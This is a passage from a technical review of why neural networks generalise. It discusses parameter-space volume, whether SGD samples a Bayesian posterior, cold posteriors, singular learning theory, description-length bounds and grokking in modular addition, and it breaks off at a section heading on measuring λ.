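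Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, study targets that a narrow "teacher" network could produce. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains their result: redundant parameters give simple targets a relatively large prior probability, and the number of examples needed for good generalisation grows with the logarithm of one over that probability.

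For example, take a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, whose weights can each be −1, 0 or 1. It has 101,000 weights. To copy a teacher with five hidden units, it needs the teacher's 505 weights and a zero output weight for each of the other 995 units, whose incoming weights then don't matter. A random draw copies the teacher with probability at least 3^(−1,500), so with 50,000 examples the formula above limits the average error to about 3%. Counting all 101,000 weights would give a bound above 50%, which is useless for two classes.

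This argument explains how a large network can generalise without help from SGD, but it requires a suitable teacher. It also gives only an upper limit on the error of random fits, so it can't show whether SGD does better.

### Where random search provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that gradient descent can do better. They study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning that a few row patterns combine to give all its rows. The learner represents its answer as a product of d matrices,

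W = W_d … W₂W₁,

possibly with a nonlinear function between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension k is the width.

They prove that as the width grows, random search becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. With two matrices, each entry of W is a sum of k random products, so for large k the entries behave like independent normal variables. The training measurements then give no information about measurements in unrelated directions, just as three known values gave no information about f(0) when all functions were equally likely. For normally distributed weights, the remaining benefit from the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in the linear, two-matrix case, provided the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

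Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so the prior matches the target when the unknown matrix also has rank one. For that case, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of random search generalising badly falls like 1/d, under further conditions including linear layers and rescaled weights.

In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, random search did better in deeper networks and worse in wider ones. The width theorem excludes ReLU, and in the experiments random search with ReLU needed too many draws to be practical. The theorem also keeps the allowed training error fixed as the width grows, so it leaves open whether random search could work with a stricter limit at each width. The result proves that gradient descent is sometimes necessary, but not how often it is necessary in ordinary networks.

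### Measuring volume without guessing

Pakman and colleagues avoided guessing by estimating how many parameter settings give each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They used networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, so this number, g(A, Q), is finite. Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, changes a few weights at a time and accepts a move to (A′, Q′) with probability

min[1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)].

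This favours rare combinations. Since g is unknown at the start, the algorithm raises its estimate of g for a combination each time it visits that combination. It does this by smaller and smaller factors until it visits all combinations about equally often. The estimates are then proportional to the true counts.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the smallest network tested, which has 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image, and "trained" is the test accuracy after gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images.

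| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage is greatest when data are scarce and generally shrinks as the training set grows. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). That study used larger datasets and methods from molecular simulation. It often found that typical low-loss networks generalised as well as those trained by SGD, or better, although in one example the effect disappeared in wide enough networks. Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had also found that the most common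 networks that fitted a small artificial dataset of spirals had very high test accuracy.

The evidence that gradient descent's advantage shrinks depends on the measure used. On MNIST, its lead fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, but the ratio of the random networks' error to the trained networks' error rose from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points at 600 images in every architecture tested, so extending the trend to full-sized datasets is speculative.

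Even this method takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm must test the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images after every proposed change. The longest run took 645 hours, nearly four weeks, with several graphics processors working in parallel. It is also unclear whether binary weights behave like the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

Other researchers compare the volumes around individual solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes earlier experiments that trained one network on correct data and others on the same data plus mislabelled examples. The networks trained with mislabelled examples also fitted the correct data, but they generalised poorly and occupied much smaller regions. This is consistent with the volume hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because small regions could still have more total volume if there were enough of them.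 Something similar happened with the σ = 8 networks, where each simple function was far more probable than a typical complex one, but there were so many complex functions that together they made up most of the probability.

Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is a fundamental explanation. Which regions of parameter space generalise well depends on the target function, so the volume hypothesis can't be true of an architecture alone. They regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Simple functions occupy large volumes whatever the task, and this helps generalisation only when the target is simple too.

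## Does gradient descent sample solutions as a Bayesian would?

Guess and check, the method of redrawing parameters at random until they fit the data, samples functions from a Bayesian posterior. It finds a function f that fits the training set S with probability

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the function's prior probability and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. SGD also starts from random parameters, so it has some probability P_SGD(f | S) of ending at each function. To call SGD a Bayesian sampler is to claim that

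P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S).

If gradient descent samples solutions as a Bayesian would, a trained network is roughly one random draw from the posterior, and most of its generalisation comes from untrained networks' bias towards some functions over others.

### Comparing the two probabilities

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both probabilities directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from new random parameters, stopped each run once the network made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

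Guess and check would take far too long on 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. On any fixed set of inputs, the outputs of a very wide random network approximately follow a joint normal distribution. Once the training outputs are known, linear algebra gives the distribution of the test outputs. The researchers drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as the label.

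The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions held 90% of the probability in each, and the two estimates of a function's probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier found close agreement on functions of seven bits, but also some signs that SGD can diverge from the posterior.

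The agreement is less remarkable than it seems from the number 10³⁰. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is approximately a product with one factor per image. If ten images were ambiguous and the rest easy, the error rates on those ten would determine the probabilities of all 1,024 likely functions. To a first approximation, the experiment shows that SGD and the posterior get the same images wrong at similar rates.

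The posterior in this experiment also differs slightly from the one that guess and check samples. It treats the labels as numerical targets of −1 and 1, so it depends on the size of each output as well as its sign. This may partly explain why SGD did no better than the posterior here, although it clearly beat guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The amount of data may be another reason. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, and Mingard and colleagues found that the agreement improved as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples.

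The posterior doesn't depend on the batch size, but SGD's results do. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues consider such differences too small to explain why networks generalise at all.

Randomising 20% of the training labels made SGD and the posterior differ more. The trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so about three-quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

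Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for the match between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. A function's posterior probability reflects its volume in parameter space, while the probability that SGD finds it depends on the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with large volumes will probably have large basins too. Noisy labels make the volumes of the competing functions more equal, so other features of training have more influence on which one SGD finds. On this account, the match should be good on easy problems with clean labels and worse elsewhere, which fits the results so far.

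### Adding the right noise

Another argument for the Bayesian view comes from the mathematics of random motion. Let U(θ) be −ln(likelihood × prior). Lowering U is ordinary training, with weight decay if the prior on the parameters is normal. Langevin dynamics adds noise to each step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − h∇U(θ(t)) + √(2hT) ξ.

Here h is the step size, T is the temperature, and ξ contains a new standard normal draw for each parameter. With small steps and a long enough run, the probability density of being at θ becomes proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T). At T = 1, this is the posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) works through the equivalence for a two-layer network.

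A single parameter with U = aθ²/2 shows how this works. Each step multiplies θ by (1 − ha) and adds noise of variance 2hT. The variance v stops changing when

v = (1 − ha)²v + 2hT, which gives v = T / [a(1 − ha/2)].

The posterior variance is 1/a. With T = 1 and ha = 0.2, the sampler's variance is 11% too large, and the error disappears as h shrinks. The Metropolis-Hastings acceptance test would remove the error, but it requires too much computation for most networks.

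When U has several valleys, the time the sampler spends in each is, in the long run, proportional to that valley's total posterior probability. If two valleys are equally deep but one is twice as wide in each of ten directions, the sampler spends 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long in the wider one. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses this to explain why a single posterior sample often predicts better than the parameters with the lowest loss.

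### The noise that SGD already has

SGD gets its noise from the random choice of examples in each batch. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this noise can replace the artificial kind. They make four assumptions:

- The noise is normally distributed.
- Its covariance C is constant near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough to treat time as continuous.
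- The loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

SGD with a constant learning rate η then settles into a normal distribution around the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) C,

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and B is the batch size. For n examples, the posterior covariance is A⁻¹/n.

With one parameter, SGD's variance is ηC/(2BA), which equals the posterior's 1/(nA) when η = 2B/(nC). With more parameters, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior's variance in every direction. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in one direction and 9 in another, independent direction. The learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior (in KL divergence) gives 0.2 times the posterior's variance in the first direction and 1.8 times in the second. Mandt and colleagues prove that SGD samples the posterior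 exactly if the matrix (2B/n)C⁻¹ replaces the learning rate, but for a network with a million parameters that matrix has a trillion entries.

Deep networks break most of these assumptions. In an overparameterised network, many changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions. The noise also varies and can vanish once the network fits every example. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks without nonlinear steps. When the labels contain no noise, SGD's distribution collapses to a single point, as it does for ordinary gradient descent. Noisy labels produce something like Langevin dynamics for a while, though the researchers suspect that the distribution eventually collapses in this case too. The noise may also not be normally distributed. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in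 *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cite evidence that large deviations are unusually frequent even with large batches.

Even if all four assumptions held, the analysis would describe SGD only near one minimum. Mandt and colleagues point out that the time needed to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, and that their assumptions often fail in the early phase, when SGD is still searching. But that phase largely determines which minimum SGD settles in, which matters most for generalisation. Practitioners also usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the noise before SGD can explore other minima.

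*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the problem as one of the order in which two limits are taken. If Langevin dynamics first runs forever and the noise then shrinks to zero, the network ends up in the region the posterior favours. If the noise is zero from the start, the network can stay forever in the first valley it enters.

Recent work therefore makes a more limited claim. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes SGD with small steps and small batches as sampling a tempered posterior, whose temperature depends on the learning rate and batch size and need not be 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions SGD can reach, and report experiments that support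 this. That adjustment could matter a great deal, because a function that occupies a large volume of parameter space is still unlikely to be learned if SGD rarely reaches that volume.

### Samples from the posterior itself

Researchers can also sample the posterior as accurately as possible and compare its predictions with those of trained networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over the surface U. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, each computed from the whole dataset, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. With enough time, its samples follow the true posterior.

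In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run HMC for a 20-layer convolutional network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million SGD passes through the data.

A Bayesian averages the predictions of many posterior samples. One trained network would be at most one sample, so the fairer comparison is with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. The table also includes Langevin dynamics with small batches. It measures distance as the total variation between predicted class probabilities, averaged over test images.

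| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Same top answer as HMC (%) | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one run against two others | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| One SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |

If SGD sampled networks from the posterior, the ensemble should be about as close to HMC as separate HMC runs are to each other, allowing for the ensemble's smaller size. Its distance from HMC is about 55% larger than the distance between those runs. But it is about as close to HMC as Langevin dynamics is, and Langevin dynamics is designed to sample the posterior. HMC is itself an imperfect reference, because its runs gave consistent values for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but differences in some individual weights showed that the runs were exploring different regions.

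### Cold posteriors

The year before, Wenzel and colleagues had reported that the Bayesian posterior predicts worse than a single network trained with SGD. They used a variant of Langevin dynamics on two tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 images and judging whether film reviews were positive. Predictions improved when they used a cold posterior, with the temperature set below 1. For the images, temperatures below 1/10 were clearly better, and even 1/10,000 beat both SGD and the true posterior.

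Lowering the temperature to 1/10 is equivalent to counting every observation ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, and the prior is uniform. The posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.13. At T = 1/10, the posterior is the one for 70 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Bayesian has no reason to be this much more certain, because the coin was tossed only 10 times. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers on Bayesian networks had nevertheless used low temperatures, in at least two cases by accident.

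They looked for the cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. The sampler agreed with HMC on small networks, and changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. The prior looked more suspicious, because a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, and the effect grew with network size. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect either.

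Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation. The altered copies of each image carry some extra information, so counting each image only once may understate the evidence, and a lower temperature compensates for this. When they turned off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had reported that the effect persisted in a network trained without augmentation, but called that experiment slightly inconclusive.

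Data augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used none and still found that the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Using HMC and the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy. The two groups used different samplers and priors (with variances of 1 and 1/40), so it isn't clear which result reflects the true posterior, though Izmailov and colleagues found that their results changed little over a wide range of prior variances.

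Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, suggest that the usual models assume too many labelling errors. The labels in MNIST and CIFAR are very clean, so we would learn almost nothing from labelling an image again. A cold posterior better reflects how reliable these labels are. In Gaussian process regression, a cold posterior is exactly the ordinary posterior under a different prior, but this equivalence doesn't hold for classification.

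Cooling sometimes corrects an error introduced by the approximation method. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies a low-compute method that treats all parameters as independent. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two parameters, each with posterior variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9. The true variance of the sum is 0.2. The method gives each parameter a variance of 0.19, so the sum has variance 0.38, and a temperature of about 0.53 restores the correct value. A better score at low temperature therefore does not by itself show a problem with the exact posterior.

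No single explanation of the cold posterior effect covers every case. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which the effect depended on the architecture and persisted in some models trained without data augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors performed better in a Bayesian version of deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature stops affecting predictions when there is enough data, but the Q-learning network starts with very little data.

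### Likely functions and correct uncertainty

The evidence supports calling SGD Bayesian in one limited sense. On clean problems with low test error, the functions SGD is likely to find are largely those with high posterior probability, and the two probabilities mostly match to within a factor of ten. This supports the view that much of the inductive bias is present before training. The match doesn't depend on SGD reaching a steady state, and Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs as soon as training error reached zero.

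The evidence that gradient descent gets uncertainty right is much weaker. A well-calibrated network is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Izmailov and colleagues found that single SGD networks were far too confident. HMC, the closest approximation to the posterior, was somewhat too cautious and wasn't the best calibrated method, while deep ensembles were among the best. On images corrupted by noise, blur and other effects, HMC's accuracy was 70.9%, about the same as a single SGD network's, compared with 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 78.8% for Langevin dynamics.

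Bayes' rule is guaranteed to give the best predictions on average only if the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood. When Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data that way, they confirmed that the exact posterior (T = 1) predicted best. Photographs and film reviews don't come from networks with random weights, so an exact posterior can still give the wrong uncertainty for them. A better sampler would not correct that, so a network's confidence should be checked on new data even if SGD turns out to follow the posterior closely.

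## Does training amount to a search for short programs?

Simple functions tend to fill large regions of parameter space, and on clean problems gradient descent mostly finds functions whose regions are large. Some researchers go further and argue that training is a search for short programs, a fast and rough version of Solomonoff induction. For this to be true, solutions that leave many parameters free must take up a lot of volume, volume must reflect program length, and gradient descent must be able to reach the programs with large volumes. The claim about free parameters has the strongest mathematical support, which comes from singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe for Bayesian models with redundant parameters.

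### How free parameters enlarge a solution

Suppose a single parameter w has a best value of 0. If the loss rises above its minimum as w², it stays within 0.0001 of the minimum while w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss rises as w⁴, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. A parameter with no effect on the output can take any value.

For solutions with many parameters, let V(ε) be the prior probability of the settings around a solution whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

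V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for a parameter with no effect. When the loss is an ordinary bowl in d parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

Suppose the output depends only on the product w₁w₂, whose best value is 0. If either parameter is zero, the other can take any value. With both parameters uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the loss (w₁w₂)² is below 0.0001 is about 0.056. For the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂², the chance is about 0.00008, roughly 700 times smaller. The product has λ = 1/2 and the bowl has λ = 1. Networks contain many such products. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't matter, so a four-unit network has more freedom in its weights when the task needs only three units.

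A Bayesian who has seen n examples mostly keeps settings whose total excess loss is around 1 or less, which means an excess of about 1/n per example. These settings have a prior share of about n^(−λ). Multiplying this share by the likelihood e^(−nL), where L is the lowest loss per example in the region, and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest F. Suppose region A has L = 0.010 and λ = 50, and region B has L = 0.012 and λ = 20, so B fits slightly worse but is simpler. With 10,000 examples, F is about 560 for A and 304 for B, so the posterior is almost entirely in B. With 200,000 examples, F is about 2,610 for A and 2,644 for B, so the posterior is almost entirely in A. It moves from B to A at about 180,000 examples.

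The coefficient λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, cites Watanabe's result that the expected excess loss of the averaged predictions approaches λ/n as the number of examples, n, grows. With 50,000 examples, a million parameters in an ordinary bowl would give λ = 500,000 and an excess loss of 10, which is too large to be useful, but λ = 500 would give 0.01. A learner with far more parameters than examples can therefore still predict well if λ is small enough.

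### The limits of a large-sample formula

The formula ignores the constant c, which can matter with finite data. In a model with 1,000 parameters, each parameter w might add w² to the loss near one solution and 100w² near another. Both solutions have λ = 500, but the second's region is ten times narrower in every direction, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. With a million examples, λ ln n is about 6,900 for both, and the narrowness adds about 2,300 to the free energy of the second.

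In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that singular learning theory becomes exact for any fixed network with enough data, but that networks have so many parameters that the errors at realistic sample sizes could be enormous. Vaintrob also points out that the limit requires exact singularities. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has a learning coefficient λ of 1/2, because the second term is larger when w is very close to zero. But w⁴ is larger until |w| falls below 0.01, where both terms equal 0.00000001, so a Bayesian learner with fewer than about 100 million examples would behave as though λ were 1/4.

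### Low λ and simplicity

Volume favours simple functions only if the functions with low λ are the simple ones. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that nothing in the theory ensures this. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

and has seen only that f(1) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 fits, and so does f(x) = x⁴. Most people would guess the constant. To produce it, however, the learner has to hold a product of five parameters at 1, whereas x⁴ needs only θ₁ = 1 and lets the products vanish in many ways. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ of the natural solutions, and concludes that a learner can satisfy all the theory's assumptions and still prefer complex functions.

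One commenter disputes the ranking, and a direct calculation gives both functions the same λ. Matching either function over a range of inputs requires five correct coefficients. Each adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is one parameter or a product of several, so λ is 5/2 for both. But when a product must be zero, the volume also gains logarithmic factors, as it did with w₁w₂, and for small ε these give x⁴ more volume. Skalse is therefore right about which function this learner favours, although λ alone doesn't distinguish them.

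Other replies call the example pathological because its redundancy is built into the formula. In a ReLU network with one input, the function consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing the function. Simpler functions therefore leave the parameters more freedom. Skalse accepts that low λ probably goes with simplicity in networks, but he objects that singular learning theory doesn't supply this fact about the parameter-function map. He argues that if we add it as an assumption, we can explain generalisation without the rest of the theory.

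Foré answers that λ is defined by the data source, the prior and the map together, so the theory does take the map into account. That corrects one of Skalse's statements but doesn't resolve the main objection. A theorem that holds for every map can't explain why a neural network's map suits photographs or text better than that polynomial's map does.

The two sides agreed on most of this. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, separated the question of how overparameterised models can generalise at all from that of why neural networks in particular do. He thought the theory nearly answers the first, if one ignores the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling and the reliance on unlimited data. He said it only reduces the second to explaining why networks reach low λ and low loss on natural data. Skalse agreed, so the case for calling training a search for programs needs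 support from outside the theory.

### From volume to description length

Bushnaq's early sketch treated Bayesian learning on networks as a form of Solomonoff induction. In December 2025, Bushnaq replaced it with a more careful derivation, in which a Bayesian mixture of all the parameter settings in a bounded region, with a uniform prior, predicts a sequence of binary labels. Some probabilistic program must produce the labels, but the inputs can be chosen in any way.

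Choose any setting θ* that predicts well and any tolerance ε. Let C be the cost in bits of finding θ* to that tolerance,

C = log₂(total volume / volume of settings that match θ*),

where a setting matches if its log-probabilities are within ε of those of θ* on every possible input. Then

expected total loss ≤ expected total loss of θ* + nε + C.

The proof is the same as for mixtures of predictors. The matching settings hold a share 2^(−C) of the prior, which adds C bits to the bound on the mixture's loss. Each matching setting loses at most nε bits more than θ* over the n labels.

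Suppose a network has a million parameters, of which 500 must each lie within a particular hundredth of their range and the others have no effect. The others add nothing to C, so C is 500 × log₂ 100, or about 3,300 bits. For 50,000 labels, that is less than 0.07 bits per label.

They act like padding in a program. If every program has N bits but a particular one needs only its first ℓ, the remaining N − ℓ bits can take any values. So 2^(N−ℓ) of the 2^N possible bit strings are versions of that program, a share of 2^(−ℓ), which is its weight in a Solomonoff-style prior. This parallel is the main reason to think a uniform draw of parameters might resemble a uniform draw of programs.

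Unlike Watanabe's theorem, the bound doesn't require unlimited data or inputs drawn independently from one source. It would cover a learner that sees animals photographed outdoors and then has to classify animals photographed indoors. But it limits only a running total, and only for a learner that keeps updating. If 500 of the 3,300 bits concern only indoor scenes, the Bayesian may lose those bits when the indoor photographs begin. The theorem doesn't cover a trained network that no longer updates. Because the bound applies to arbitrary inputs, settings must match on all of them, so C may be much larger than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, which averages over the training distribution.

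The derivation also does not establish anything about program length, because C measures volume. To replace C with program length, one would have to show that the network can implement a program of ℓ bits with a C of about ℓ bits plus a constant. Bushnaq thinks this is false for many architectures, since the theorem applies equally to a family of polynomials. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps is a better candidate, because it can in principle run any program within certain limits of time and memory. Even for such a transformer, his attempts left a multiplier on ℓ, because it is hard to build the simulation so that unused parameters can take any values without disturbing it. A constant overhead of 10,000 bits would be added only once, but a multiplier of 20 would give a 1,000-bit program a C of 20,000 bits, and a longer program in a more convenient form could easily have a lower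 C.

The theorem also doesn't show that a good θ* exists. It needs a parameter setting that predicts the data well with the network's limited computing power, and Bushnaq says he doesn't know why so many real problems allow one. The proof doesn't involve SGD either. The bound is for an average over the entire parameter space, while training follows a single path through it.

### Small circuits instead of short programs

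Most networks perform a fixed number of steps on each input, so they are more like circuits, which are fixed arrangements of small operations, than like programs. With a loop, a program that applies a rule 1,000 times is hardly longer than one that applies it once, whereas a circuit generally needs 1,000 copies of the rule unless there is a shortcut. Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits, or something very close to that.

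*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects circuit size with the parameters of a ResNet, a network in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot considers the set of functions that a binary circuit can approximate to within ε using at most cε^(−γ) nodes. With γ = 3, for instance, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the permitted number of nodes by 1,000. Jacot shows that when γ is greater than 2, the set is convex, so any weighted average of functions in the set is also in it.

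The threshold of 2 comes from random sampling, which needs about 1/ε² samples to estimate an average to within ε. A circuit can compute the average of a great many functions by evaluating crude versions of many of them and precise corrections for a few. If γ exceeds 2, the precise corrections take up most of the computation, and the total stays proportional to ε^(−γ). If γ is below 2, the crude sampling alone takes about ε^(−2) computation, which exceeds the limit of ε^(−γ). Jacot calls the range above 2 "Harder than Monte Carlo".

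Convexity makes it possible to define a norm that is small for functions that small circuits can approximate. A weighted sum of the absolute values of a ResNet's parameters gives a second norm. Jacot proves that the two norms bound each other almost tightly, so fitting the data with the smallest parameter norm amounts to finding a circuit whose number of nodes is within a power of 2 of the minimum. If that means at most the square of the minimum, the circuit might have a million nodes when a thousand would be enough.

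This is a more plausible target for networks than the shortest program, and it links a recognised measure of complexity to a quantity that training could penalise. But ordinary training doesn't minimise this norm. Weight decay penalises the squares of the parameters instead. Even with the right penalty, gradient descent could stop short of the minimum, because a convex set of functions doesn't make the loss convex in the parameters.

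### Reading an algorithm off the weights

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) draws on what researchers have found inside trained networks. He hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. By a program he means any composition of small pieces that each act on a few inputs, so circuits count. He says that many researchers at AI companies already hold some version of this hypothesis.

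His clearest case is a small transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trains on about 30% of them. It soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the rest. Training continues, though the training loss can barely fall any further. Much later, accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

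Around the time of the jump, a structure appears in the weights. The network represents each number a as a position on a circle, through cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), for a few frequencies ω = 2πk/113 with k a whole number. Later layers combine the two inputs with the identity

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and the matching one for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to the sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over its frequencies.

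For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, since 150 = 113 + 37. When c = 37, the angle is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine is 1. When c = 38, the cosine is still 0.998 at k = 1, but it is −0.61 at k = 40. Using several frequencies therefore separates the right answer from all the others. Researchers have confirmed these steps by removing parts of the network and observing the effects.

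This shows that gradient descent can find a general algorithm from examples alone. The algorithm is much more compact than a table of the training answers, which would take about 26,000 bits (3,800 answers at 6.8 bits each). But it is much longer than the shortest program, which would add the numbers and take the remainder. With five frequencies, the network has to store 1,130 sines and cosines that a program could compute from a formula. The network found a solution that is compact for its own architecture, which fits the circuit view better than the idea that training closely resembles Solomonoff induction.

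Furman also acknowledges that weight decay drives the change in this case. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the penalty on large weights favours the trigonometric one. The preference therefore comes partly from the loss, and it is unclear how far the example applies to networks that generalise without such a penalty.

Grokking also counts against treating SGD as a Bayesian sampler throughout training. The number of examples is fixed during a run, so if the algorithm has the lower λ and fits as well as the memorised table, its free energy is lower from the start and a Bayesian would prefer it immediately. In the discussion of Skalse's post, one commenter argues that networks which memorise modular addition show how different SGD is from Bayesian sampling. Skalse replies that the posterior gives memorising solutions some weight, so some runs should end in them. That could explain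 runs that never generalise, but not the long delay in runs that do.

Furman's example of a larger network is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. They traced a unit that responds to dog heads back to units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector uses detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many categories share the same early edge detectors. The weights encode a composition of parts, but nobody has shown that it is the smallest composition that would work.

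Such clean results are rare. Furman replies that failing to find a program doesn't mean there is none. In a well-known thought experiment, neuroscientists who could only probe and disable the transistors of a games console's processor would never discover its software, because they would be looking at the wrong level. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the mess inside networks refutes the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since neither a readable network nor an unreadable one would count against it.

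A more basic difficulty is saying what a learned program is. A complete table and the trigonometric algorithm compute the same function on the 12,769 pairs, so the program can't be just the function and must depend on the parameters. But parameters vary continuously, and one can move smoothly from a network that runs one algorithm to one that runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Furman hopes the geometry of redundant parameters will supply the boundaries between programs. For example, when a unit stops affecting the output, the network has in effect become a smaller one. He says the hypothesis needs a formal notion of a space of programs, which doesn't exist yet.

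### Measuring λ in trained networks

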